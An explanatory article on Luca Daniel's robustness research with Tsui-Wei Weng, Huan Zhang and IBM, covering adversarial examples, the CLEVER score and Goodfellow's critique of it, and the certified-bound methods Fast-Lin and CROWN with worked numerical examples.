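# Luca Daniel's work on neural network robustness with Tsui-Wei Weng, Huan Zhang and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab

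## The people, the laboratory and the question they shared

Luca Daniel is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who worked on numerical simulation before neural networks. From 2018, Daniel supervised and co-wrote a series of papers about how far someone can alter an input, such as a photograph, before a neural network's answer changes. The main co-authors were Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng, then Daniel's doctoral student; Huan Zhang, a member of Cho-Jui Hsieh's group at another university; and several researchers at IBM. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which MIT and IBM run together, funded part of the work.

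At the time, engineers mostly judged a network's robustness by attacking it and recording how large a change the attack needed. An attack can expose a weakness, but its failure doesn't show that the next attack will fail too. Daniel and his co-authors wanted numbers that hold against every possible attack, and ways to compute them quickly on networks of more than a few dozen neurons. Other groups had the same goal. Verification programs in 2026 still use some of the collaboration's methods.

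### The smallest change that alters an answer

An image classifier takes a number for each pixel and colour, computes a score for every class, and answers with the class that scores highest. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that alterations too small for a person to notice can change that answer. An input altered slightly to change a classifier's answer is called an adversarial example. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the first paper in the series, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) name self-driving cars and malware detection among the uses that adversarial examples put in doubt.

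The papers use norms to measure how slight a change to an input is. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. All inputs within distance ε of a given input form its perturbation ball. The choice of norm matters because an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 lets every pixel change by 0.1 at once, whereas in an ℓ2 ball of the same radius, if one pixel changes by 0.1, no other pixel can change.

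The minimum adversarial distortion of an input is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. It depends on both the input and the network, so the same network may be more robust around one photograph than another. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer and usually needs a larger change. The definition doesn't require the original answer to be correct, but in their experiments Weng and colleagues skipped images that the network had already misclassified.

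Any successful attack gives an upper bound on this quantity. If someone has found an adversarial example at distance 0.25, the minimum cannot exceed 0.25. A guarantee requires a certified lower bound, a radius within which provably no adversarial example exists.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a picture has two pixels, with brightness *a* and *b* between 0 and 1, and a classifier labels it cat or dog. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class, so the rival wins when the margin is negative. Let the margin of cat over dog be 3*a* − *b* − 0.8. When *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the margin is 0.6, so the classifier answers cat.

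One attacker darkens the first pixel by 0.25. The margin drops to −0.15 and the answer becomes dog, so 0.25 is an upper bound, in the ℓ∞ norm, on the smallest change that flips the answer. A better attacker darkens the first pixel by 0.2 and brightens the second by 0.2, which gives a margin of −0.2 and lowers the bound to 0.2. Neither attacker has learned whether a change of 0.12 would also work. Finding out requires reasoning about every picture in the ball together. If each pixel moves by at most ε, the term 3*a* falls by at most 3ε and *b* rises by at most ε, so the margin falls by at most 4ε. Since the margin starts at 0.6, no change up to 0.6 ÷ 4 = 0.15 makes the dog win, but a larger one can. An analyst with a cruder estimate, such as a fall of at most 5ε, would certify only 0.6 ÷ 5 = 0.12. That is lower than the true limit of 0.15, but the certificate is still valid because every picture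 within 0.12 gets the answer cat.

Real networks are much harder to treat this way. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 coordinates, and an ImageNet photograph, at the size Weng and colleagues used, has 150,528. The slope of the margin also changes from one input to another. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and each neuron that switches between the two changes the slope. Weng, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) that the number of possible on-off patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Guy Katz and colleagues had shown in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Reluplex, the exact program Katz's group built, could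 take a few hours to check one input on a network with 300 hidden neurons.

Reluplex does finish on toy networks, and the Fast-Lin paper, which introduced the faster, approximate method of that name, reports all three numbers for the same images on a network with two layers of 20 neurons each. The figures are ℓ∞ averages over 100 images of digits. A strong attack succeeded at 0.0806, the true minimum was 0.0777, and Fast-Lin certified 0.0309. The attack was therefore within 4% of the true minimum, while the certificate reached only about 40% of it. However, only the exact calculation could show that the attack was this close, and in 2018 nobody could do that calculation for networks of practical size.

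A second problem with relying on attacks is central to the argument of the CLEVER paper of January 2018, which proposed a robustness score of that name. Engineers often defend a network by using an attack to generate adversarial examples, then retraining the network on them with the correct labels. The retrained network may resist that attack but still fail against another, so testing it with the same attack can overstate its robustness.

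### Who did what

Daniel's profile at the MIT Research Laboratory of Electronics, *Luca Daniel*, lists integral equation solvers, model order reduction, uncertainty quantification, inverse problems and robust optimisation as research interests. Model order reduction replaces a large system of equations, such as one describing a radio circuit, with a much smaller system that behaves almost identically. Uncertainty quantification studies how variation in a model's inputs, such as small manufacturing flaws, affects its outputs. The listed applications include radio-frequency circuits, silicon photonics and magnetic resonance scanners, and end with the robustness of deep neural networks. Asking how far a network's scores can drift while its input stays within a perturbation ball is nearly the same as asking how far a circuit's output can drift while its components stay within tolerance.

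Weng and Zhang did much of the work together. Both papers already described list them as equal contributors, as do two more from the same year: *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the method CROWN. Zhang worked in Hsieh's group, first at the University of California, Davis, and then at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and was never Daniel's student. The public code for CLEVER and Fast-Lin is in Zhang's online repositories, so these methods should not be credited to Daniel's group alone.

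The affiliations on the four papers show how the arrangement shifted within a single year.

| Paper | Authors at MIT | Zhang and Hsieh's university | Authors at IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, by Weng and colleagues | Weng, Daniel | UC Davis | Pin-Yu Chen, Dong Su, Yupeng Gao |
| Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues | Weng, Hongge Chen, Duane Boning, Daniel | UC Davis | none |
| Extensions of CLEVER, by Weng and colleagues | Weng, Daniel | UCLA | Weng, Pin-Yu Chen, Aurelie Lozano |
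| CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues | Weng, Daniel | UCLA | Zhang, Pin-Yu Chen |

Weng and Zhang each had ties to both a university and IBM. Weng listed MIT and IBM Research as affiliations on the October 2018 paper on extensions of CLEVER, and Zhang worked on CROWN during an internship at IBM Research. Jinfeng Yi of Tencent co-wrote the CLEVER paper, and Zhao Song and Inderjit Dhillon of the University of Texas at Austin co-wrote the Fast-Lin paper.

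Pin-Yu Chen was the most regular collaborator from IBM. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's staff page for Chen describes a principal research scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center who works on adversarial machine learning and leads projects in the joint laboratory. Sijia Liu, also at IBM, joined Chen on later papers with Daniel's students.

Weng gathered the early work into a doctoral thesis, *Evaluating robustness of neural networks* (September 2020), which Daniel advised in MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science. The thesis covers five methods. CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion without proving it. Fast-Lin computes certified lower bounds for ReLU networks, CROWN for networks with other activation functions, and CNN-Cert for convolutional networks. PROVEN gives a probabilistic guarantee.

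The thesis covers both deliberate attacks and changes made without malicious intent. That brings it closer to Daniel's older field, where disturbances usually come from chance variation. Weng calls CLEVER the first robustness score, but Weng and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko had already proposed a measure that did not depend on any attack. That measure applied only to networks with one hidden layer.

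### The MIT-IBM laboratory

MIT and IBM announced the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab on 7 September 2017, a few months before the CLEVER paper appeared. MIT said in the founding announcement that IBM would invest $240 million over ten years and that more than 100 scientists, professors and students would take part. The laboratory funds projects that MIT faculty and IBM researchers run jointly. David Cox, its director on the IBM side, said in IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, "If you just throw money over the wall, it's not going to work." He thinks the arrangement works mainly because IBM put its own researchers on the MIT campus, where students can come over and work with them.

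The pairing could give a doctoral student an adviser at MIT and a second mentor at IBM. Hinkel (2026), in *From MIT to IBM, expediting AI and quantum deployment*, describes Irene (Ching-Yun) Ko, who finished a PhD at MIT in 2024 and now works at IBM. Ko worked with IBM researchers from the first day because the laboratory funded the doctorate, with Daniel as adviser and Chen as the IBM partner.

The laboratory's contribution to the 2018 papers is harder to determine. In the October paper on extensions of CLEVER, Weng and Daniel acknowledge its partial support. The Fast-Lin paper has no IBM author, but Daniel and Weng thank the laboratory there too, along with a programme that MIT ran with the Russian university Skoltech. Zhang and Hsieh credit the US National Science Foundation and computing resources from Google Cloud and NVIDIA. The laboratory's own catalogue, *Robustness*, includes the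 CLEVER, CROWN and CNN-Cert papers but omits Fast-Lin. The laboratory seems to have supplied co-authors for most of the work in 2018 and helped to pay for the MIT side of it throughout the year, though none of the acknowledgements gives an amount.

MIT and IBM relaunched the laboratory as the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab on 29 April 2026 and added quantum computing to its programme, according to MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI* (2026). Cox and Aude Oliva of MIT remain its directors, and each of the three research areas (AI, algorithms and quantum computing) also has one leader from MIT and one from IBM. Daniel's robustness work was a small part of the laboratory's programme, which included more than 210 projects between 2017 and 2026 and involved over 150 MIT faculty members and over 200 IBM researchers, according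 to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's retrospective page, *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*.

Beyond the co-written papers, there is little public record of what Daniel has said about reliable AI. Daniel was one of six faculty members who spoke at MIT's Symposium on Robust, Interpretable AI on 20 November 2018. The account of that talk comes from Aleksander Madry, an MIT computer scientist who opened the symposium. Madry said in an interview for MIT News' *3Q* that Daniel was working on how to gauge how well a deep learning system holds up when it matters most, and added that people who use such systems need to be able to measure the reliability of each output. Madry's emphasis on each output fits the mathematics well, because the minimum adversarial distortion is defined for one input at a time.

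## The CLEVER score of 2018 and the dispute over it

Weng and colleagues built CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) by combining a short, sound calculus argument with a statistical estimate of the one quantity the argument needs. The estimate makes the score practical for full-size ImageNet networks, but it is also the subject of the dispute.

### From a slope to a radius

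The margin at the original input is *g*, and its local Lipschitz constant *L* is the steepest rate at which the margin can change anywhere in the perturbation ball. Moving the input by a distance *r* lowers the margin by at most *L* × *r*, so the rival class cannot win as long as *r* is smaller than *g*/*L*. If *g* = 3 and *L* = 6, for example, no change smaller than 0.5 can flip the answer to that rival. To cover every wrong answer, the analyst repeats the calculation for each rival class and keeps the smallest result. The resulting radius also can't exceed *R*, the radius of the ball over which *L* holds.

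For a smooth function, *L* is the largest size the gradient reaches in the ball. The gradient is the list of the margin's slopes along each input coordinate. If the change is measured in the ℓ2 norm, the gradient's size is its Euclidean length; for the ℓ∞ norm, it is the sum of the slopes' absolute values. The two-pixel classifier described earlier has slopes of 3 and −1, so *L* = 4 in the ℓ∞ case, and 0.6 ÷ 4 gives the same 0.15 as before. Hein and Andriushchenko had derived this bound for differentiable classifiers in 2017. Weng and colleagues gave a shorter proof and extended the bound to ReLU networks, which have kinks where no gradient exists.

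In a real network, *L* is much harder to find. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, quickly finds the slopes at one point, but *L* is a maximum over every point in a ball with up to 150,528 dimensions. Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman showed that computing *L* exactly for a ReLU network in the ℓ2 norm is NP-hard, a result that Jordan and Dimakis (2020) cite in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*.

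CLEVER therefore estimates *L* by sampling gradients. The largest gradient in a sample can fall short of the true maximum but never exceed it, so using it directly as *L* can make the radius too large and overstate the network's robustness. If the true *L* is 6 and the steepest sampled slope is 4, the calculated radius is 0.75, although an adversarial example may exist just beyond 0.5.

To correct for this, Weng and colleagues used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, such as the worst flood in a century. Under its central theorem, if the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws converges to a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end point. Gradients in the ball cannot exceed *L*, so Weng and colleagues assumed that their maxima follow a reverse Weibull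 distribution and used its end point as their estimate of *L*.

The program draws 1,024 random points in the ball, computes the size of the gradient at each and keeps the largest. It does this for 500 batches, fits a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima, divides *g* by the fitted end point, and caps the result at *R* = 5. This requires 512,000 gradients for one image and one rival class. On a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, a batch took 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50, or about 42 minutes for all 500, but Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

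They also tested whether the maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution. In every setting, the test failed to reject that distribution for at least 93% of the images. This is decent evidence about most of the maxima, but the score depends on the distribution's end point, which lies beyond all of them. The sampling is another reason for caution. In 150,528 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies just beneath its surface, so nearly every point drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius 5 is almost 5 away from the photograph. The best attack in the same paper needed changes of less than 1 on average, so the sample includes almost no points as close to the photograph as those adversarial examples.

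### Tests on eleven networks

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with two attacks on four networks for MNIST digits, four for the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and three for ImageNet. They used 500 images for each of the smaller datasets and 100 for ImageNet. The stronger attack in the ℓ2 norm was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches by optimisation for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. Some of the networks carried a defence. Defensive distillation retrains a network on the probabilities that an earlier network assigned to each class, and a bounded ReLU puts a ceiling on each neuron's output. These are the average ℓ2 results for randomly chosen target classes:

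| Network | CLEVER score | Carlini-Wagner distortion |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.432 | 1.833 |
| MNIST, 7-layer convolutional | 1.227 | 2.005 |
| the same, defensive distillation | 1.340 | 2.240 |
| the same, bounded ReLU | 2.565 | 1.923 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.597 | 0.673 |
| CIFAR-10, 7-layer convolutional | 0.146 | 0.372 |
| the same, defensive distillation | 0.307 | 0.624 |
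| the same, bounded ReLU | 0.103 | 0.303 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 |

For ResNet-50, the attack gives an upper bound of 0.647 on the true average minimum distortion, and CLEVER estimates a lower bound of 0.299. The two measures often rise or fall together. Defensive distillation raised both on CIFAR-10, and the bounded ReLU lowered both.

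If an attack fools the network with a change smaller than an image's CLEVER score, the score is not a lower bound for that image. With Inception-v3 this happened for 25% of images when the attack's target was the least likely class, 23% when it was a random class and 15% when it was the runner-up. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet the rate never rose above 4%. Weng and colleagues anticipated this objection and wrote that the Inception-v3 overshoots were fairly small. Some of the averages on smaller networks were further off. With the runner-up as target, the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer had an average score of 0.599, while the attack needed an average change of only 0.262.

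### Goodfellow's staircase

In April 2018 Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain published a short critique, *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. Gradient masking is any defence that works by making the gradient useless to an attacker. Cleverhans' *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017) illustrates this with a picture of an airplane. The attacker checks which direction of change makes "cat" more probable and pushes the picture a little that way. If tiny changes have no effect on the output, the attacker doesn't know where to push, though adversarial examples may still exist.

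Goodfellow considers an ordinary, undefended network that is easy to fool, and adds a staircase function in front of it that rounds every pixel up to the nearest of 255 levels. The rounding is invisible, and the network remains just as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient at a randomly drawn point is zero with probability one. CLEVER therefore samples only zero gradients, as if the margin were constant, and rates the network as extremely robust, which would mean a score of 5 under the algorithm's cap.

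A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theory behind CLEVER does not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. The function then satisfies the theory's condition and has a very large *L*, but sampling can detect this only at points on the ramps. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling such a point arbitrarily small.

This can happen even if nobody builds a staircase on purpose. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so Goodfellow argues that every function on a digital computer is either constant or changes in jumps. Sigmoid neurons, whose output levels off for large inputs, can become so flat that the computed slope rounds to zero. Goodfellow's complaint, as his abstract puts it, is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." CLEVER can't detect when the slope has been rounded away, so a user who gets a good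 score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

The table above may contain a mild case. A bounded ReLU is flat above its ceiling, so a neuron there passes on no gradient. On MNIST, this defence raised the score from 1.227 to 2.565, but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded with slightly smaller changes than before. Weng and colleagues had interpreted the higher score as a sign that the network was more resilient.

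### The reply and what it leaves standing

In the notes to the CLEVER code, which moved to an IBM repository, the team thanked Goodfellow for the discussion but called the comments "inappropriate and not applicable to our paper". Weng and colleagues answered more fully in October 2018, in their paper on extensions of CLEVER. They said that CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who can see inside the model and know how it processes its input, and can therefore get around a masking layer. To do this, they can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, a technique from Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. The evaluator runs the image through the staircase function as usual, but computes gradients as if the function left its input unchanged. Since the rounded image looks much like the original, the gradients should resemble those of the unmasked network.

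They tried this on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images and two transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. For random targets, the average ℓ2 score was 0.356 with no transformation, 0.262 with bit-depth reduction and 0.278 with JPEG compression. Runner-up and least likely targets gave the same pattern. The scores didn't rise, which is the right result if the transformations add no real robustness. They didn't report CLEVER scores for the same networks without the workaround, so the two sets of scores can't be compared.

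The reply is partly right about finite precision. Software such as TensorFlow computes gradients by applying the rules of calculus to the network's formulas, not by comparing rounded outputs at neighbouring points. Rounding alone therefore does not turn every gradient into zero, and Goodfellow's general claim goes too far. The saturated sigmoid is a stronger objection. Weng and colleagues answer that CLEVER uses the class scores before the final squashing step, but this avoids saturation only in the last layer, and sigmoid neurons in earlier layers can still saturate.

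The workaround also requires the evaluator to know that a mask exists, where it is, and what to replace it with. A designer who added JPEG compression knows all of this, but someone whose training procedure happened to produce flat regions may know none of it, and the score includes no warning. Weng and colleagues argue that sampling many randomly altered images will probably take CLEVER outside any small masked region around the input. That is plausible when the masking is confined to the neighbourhood of one image, but it doesn't help when the flatness is spread across the whole ball.

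Even a successful workaround does not make the theorem apply to the deployed network, which has a staircase, because the workaround's gradients belong to a network without one. When the 3-bit transformation sets the lower bits to zero, raising a pixel from 31 to 32 on the 0–255 scale moves its transformed value from 0 to 32, a jump that the bound *g*/*L* does not account for.

The October paper's other extension is for networks with smooth activations such as tanh. It uses the size of the gradient at the input, *b*, and the largest curvature in the ball, *a*. The margin after a change of size *r* is then at least *g* − *br* − ½*ar*², and the certified radius is the *r* at which this expression reaches zero. Suppose *g* = 3, the slope at the input is 2, and it can grow by 4 per unit of distance, reaching 6 at the edge of a ball of radius 1. The original formula gives 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. The second-order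 formula gives 0.82, because it doesn't assume the steepest slope applies over the whole distance. On a 7-layer CIFAR-10 network, the new score was higher for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the target was random. CLEVER has to estimate *a* by sampling too, so the second-order score isn't a proof of robustness either.

IBM presented the score to the public with less caution. In *How CLEVER is your neural network?*, slides for a London conference that same October, Chen (2018) told practitioners that CLEVER estimates a certified lower bound, below which no attack can succeed. That guarantee does not hold for the estimate, as the Inception-v3 results had already shown. Chen recommended the score mainly for comparing a model before and after a modification, to see whether it had become more robust. This is a more modest use, but masking does the most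 harm here, since a modification that merely hides gradients can look like an improvement. The slides pointed users to IBM's software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The library's documentation, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), more carefully describes CLEVER as an estimate.

### Checks against exact constants, and use since

In 2018 nobody could compare CLEVER's *L* with the true value on a network of any size. Jordan and Dimakis later made this possible for small networks by writing the search for the largest gradient as a mixed-integer program, which existing software can solve exactly but slowly. They trained 20 networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and examined 20 ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1 for each. CLEVER's estimate of *L* was on average 37% too low. An error of that size makes the score about 59% too high, turning the 0.5 of the earlier example into 0.79.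 Taking the largest of 1,000 random gradients gave an estimate 42% too low, so half a million more gradients and the Weibull fit reduced the error by only five percentage points. On networks trained on synthetic data, CLEVER's estimate of *L* was 28% too high.

*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares CLEVER with a method that tracks every rounding error. On networks with a single input, CLEVER was usually within about 1% of the true value, but at one point in the training of one network it returned roughly 127 when the true value was 2.45. Another test used a ball of radius 0.0000001 placed exactly where two ReLU neurons switch. CLEVER's result was 13% too low, while Jordan and Dimakis's program, which is meant to be exact, was 87% too low because of floating-point error. These results support Goodfellow's concern about finite precision, but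 show that it also applies to the software behind proofs.

CLEVER is still used in 2026, sometimes in altered form. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) presents it as the extreme-value approach to estimating *L*. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) uses it as a comparison metric for image classifiers, with 100 sampled points per input instead of 512,000. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), the "CLEVER score" is an average distance in feature space, which appears to be a different quantity under the same name. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) adapts the idea to predict how much computation an attacker will need to stop a vision system from detecting a person. The paper calls this version Quad-CLEVER and does not present it as a certified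 radius.

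## Certified bounds, from Fast-Lin and CROWN to the verifiers of 2026

CLEVER estimates the steepest slope in the perturbation ball from a sample, so it can miss the points where the slope is steepest. Weng, Zhang, Daniel and their co-authors presented Fast-Lin at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. Instead of sampling, it bounds every neuron with inequalities that hold across the whole ball, so its radius is a certified lower bound.

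### How Fast-Lin works

A ReLU network is hard to bound because of undecided neurons, whose input is positive for some pictures in the ball and negative for others. If there were none, the margin would be a linear function within the ball, as in the two-pixel classifier, and easy to bound.

Fast-Lin starts with the first layer, where each neuron receives a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. A change of size ε in the ℓ∞ norm can move that sum by at most ε times the total of the weights' absolute values, which gives the neuron's lowest input *l* and highest input *u*. If *l* is negative and *u* is positive, Fast-Lin uses a linear relaxation, which encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope *u*/(*u* − *l*). The upper line joins the ReLU's values at *l* and *u*, and the lower line passes through the origin. For a neuron whose input *y* ranges from −1 to 3, the slope is 0.75,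 the upper line is 0.75(*y* + 1) and the lower line is 0.75*y*.

A neuron in the second layer receives a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs. To bound that sum from below, Fast-Lin uses the lower line for each output with a positive weight and the upper line for each output with a negative weight. For an upper bound it does the opposite. Both bounds are linear functions of the original input, so a formula gives their extremes over the ball. These extremes serve as *l* and *u* for the second layer, and Fast-Lin repeats the process layer by layer until it bounds the margin.

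The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication. Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines for speed, because one matrix of slopes then serves both the upper and lower bounds. If the lower bound on the margin is positive, the chosen ε is safe. Every *l* and *u* depends on ε, so no simple formula gives the largest safe value. The program finds it by binary search, raising ε after a success and lowering it after a failure.

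Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had derived the same layer-by-layer procedure in a different way, mainly to train robust networks. They wrote the relaxed problem as a linear program (an optimisation problem with only linear terms) and bounded it using its dual (a companion problem whose solutions limit those of the original). The Fast-Lin paper acknowledges the overlap, so both groups deserve credit for the procedure.

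The same paper introduced Fast-Lip, a certified counterpart to CLEVER. Fast-Lip calculates how steep the margin could become if every undecided neuron took its worst setting, then divides the margin by that slope. It beat Fast-Lin on some shallow networks in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates. It was much weaker on deep networks. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.00008, while Fast-Lin certified 0.00134.

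### Speed, and the cost of depth

On the toy network described earlier, Fast-Lin certified a radius of 0.0309, CLEVER estimated 0.0428, and the exact value was 0.0777. CLEVER's estimate was closer, but only Fast-Lin's radius was a proven lower bound. With a third layer of 20 neurons, Fast-Lin's radius fell from 40% to 34% of the exact value.

Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, the exact verifier, on these toy networks. It was also 33 to 14,000 times faster than methods based on linear programming, whose bounds were usually little better. On a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, linear programming took 20.8 seconds per image and certified a bound of 0.0339, while Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds and certified 0.0308.

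The gap between certificate and attack was far wider on deeper networks, as these ℓ∞ averages for random targets show:

| Network | Fast-Lin certified | Attack succeeded | Attack ÷ certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.1291 | 4.2 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.1484 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.1303 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0235 | 13.8 |
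| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.0187 | 20.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0218 | 16.3 |

A loose bound in one layer widens the range of inputs to the next, so errors compound through the network. The wider range leaves more neurons that could be either active or inactive, and it increases the gap between the linear upper and lower bounds on their outputs. The smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction lies between the certified lower bound and the size of the perturbation found by a successful attack.

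Even loose certificates can help judge a defence. Adversarial training, which retrains a network on adversarial examples, raised the certified radius of a three-layer MNIST network from 0.022 to 0.173. Defensive distillation raised it only to 0.038. An attack can fail simply because it is weak, but a certified radius doesn't depend on the strength of any attack.

### Limits on any fast method

Some of this looseness may be unavoidable. By Theorem 3.1 of the Fast-Lin paper, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of a ReLU network's minimum ℓ1 adversarial distortion within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln *n* of the true value, unless P = NP. Here *n* is the number of neurons, and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. When *n* is 10,000, ln *n* is about 9.2. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer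 scientists doubt.

The proof converts set cover, a problem known to be hard, into a network. Set cover is the problem of finding the smallest number of sets from a given collection that together contain every element on a list. In the simplest version of the proof, the network has one on-off input for each set and one hidden neuron for each element, and its output is positive only when the chosen sets cover every element. If all inputs start at zero, the smallest change that makes the output positive switches on the sets of the smallest cover, and its ℓ1 size is the number of those sets. A fast, accurate approximation for networks would therefore give one for set cover, which earlier theorems rule out unless P = NP. The theorem is about the worst case, so networks trained on real data may be easier.

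Corollary 3.2 made a stronger claim from a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. If the hypothesis were true, an approximation this good would need nearly exponential time in some fixed power of *n*. In October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a machine-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in "The Exponential Time Refutation". Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT". The corollary is still correct as an if-then statement, but because its assumption is false, it no longer rules out a faster approximation, though one may not exist. Theorem 3.1 doesn't depend on the hypothesis and still holds.

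### CROWN's choice of lines

CROWN, published at NeurIPS later in 2018, keeps Fast-Lin's upper line but lets the lower line have a different slope. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU. CROWN uses slope 1 if *u* ≥ |*l*| and slope 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU.

Suppose the margin is ReLU(*x* − 1) − 0.5·ReLU(1 − *x*) + 2, and *x* can be anything from −2 to 2. The first neuron's input ranges from −3 to 1, so Fast-Lin's slope is 0.25. The second neuron's input ranges from −1 to 3, so its slope is 0.75. To bound the margin from below, Fast-Lin replaces the first neuron with its lower line, 0.25(*x* − 1), and the second with its upper line, 0.75(2 − *x*). This gives 0.625*x* + 1, which falls to −0.25 at *x* = −2, so the bound doesn't prove that the margin stays positive.

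CROWN gives the first neuron a lower line of slope 0, because 1 is smaller than 3. The bound becomes 0.375*x* + 1.25, and its lowest value is 0.5, which is also the margin's true minimum. Because this value is positive, CROWN proves that the rival class cannot win.

On the larger networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, CROWN improved on Fast-Lin's bounds, but by much less than the remaining gap. In the ℓ∞ norm, the average certified radius rose by 21% on the four-layer MNIST network, from 0.00823 to 0.00997, and by 26% on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. Zhang and colleagues write that CROWN took less than twice as long as Fast-Lin, but in their own timings for the MNIST network it took up to 2.3 times as long.

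CROWN also handles activation functions with no straight pieces. Tanh, sigmoid and arctan are S-shaped, curving upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If a neuron's input range is entirely positive, a tangent to the curve gives the upper line, and a straight line between the curve's two end points gives the lower one. If the range is entirely negative, the tangent gives the lower line and the line between the end points gives the upper one. If the range includes zero, the upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve on the positive side, while the lower line starts at the right end point and touches it on the negative side. CROWN finds these points of contact by binary search.

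For three-layer MNIST networks, CROWN certified average ℓ∞ radii of 0.0258 with ReLU, 0.0212 with sigmoid, 0.0136 with arctan and 0.0118 with tanh. Each network was trained separately, so the differences may reflect the networks' robustness as well as the tightness of CROWN's linear bounds.

CROWN's rule can also do worse than Fast-Lin's, because minimizing the area around each neuron's ReLU doesn't always give the best bound on the whole margin. One example is the margin ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 2 for all points within ℓ∞ distance 1 of (1, 0). Both neurons have inputs from −1 to 3. Fast-Lin's bound is 1.5*x*₂ + 1.25, with a minimum of −0.25. CROWN gives the first neuron's lower line a slope of 1, so its bound is 0.25*x*₁ + 1.75*x*₂ + 1.25, with a minimum of −0.5. The true minimum is 0.

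A later method, α-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing them in the direction that raises the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time. In this example the best slope is 0.75, the one Fast-Lin uses, and the bound is still only −0.25.

### From single neurons to branch and bound

No choice of lines can close that last gap, because these relaxations treat each neuron separately. At the point (1, −1), the second neuron's real output is 2, but its upper line allows 2.25. Ruling out the higher value requires considering the two neurons together.

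In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues, including Zhang and Hsieh, measured how much this restriction weakens the certificates. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the tightest relaxation of this kind exactly for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between certificates and attacks, so better lines alone could improve the certificates only slightly.

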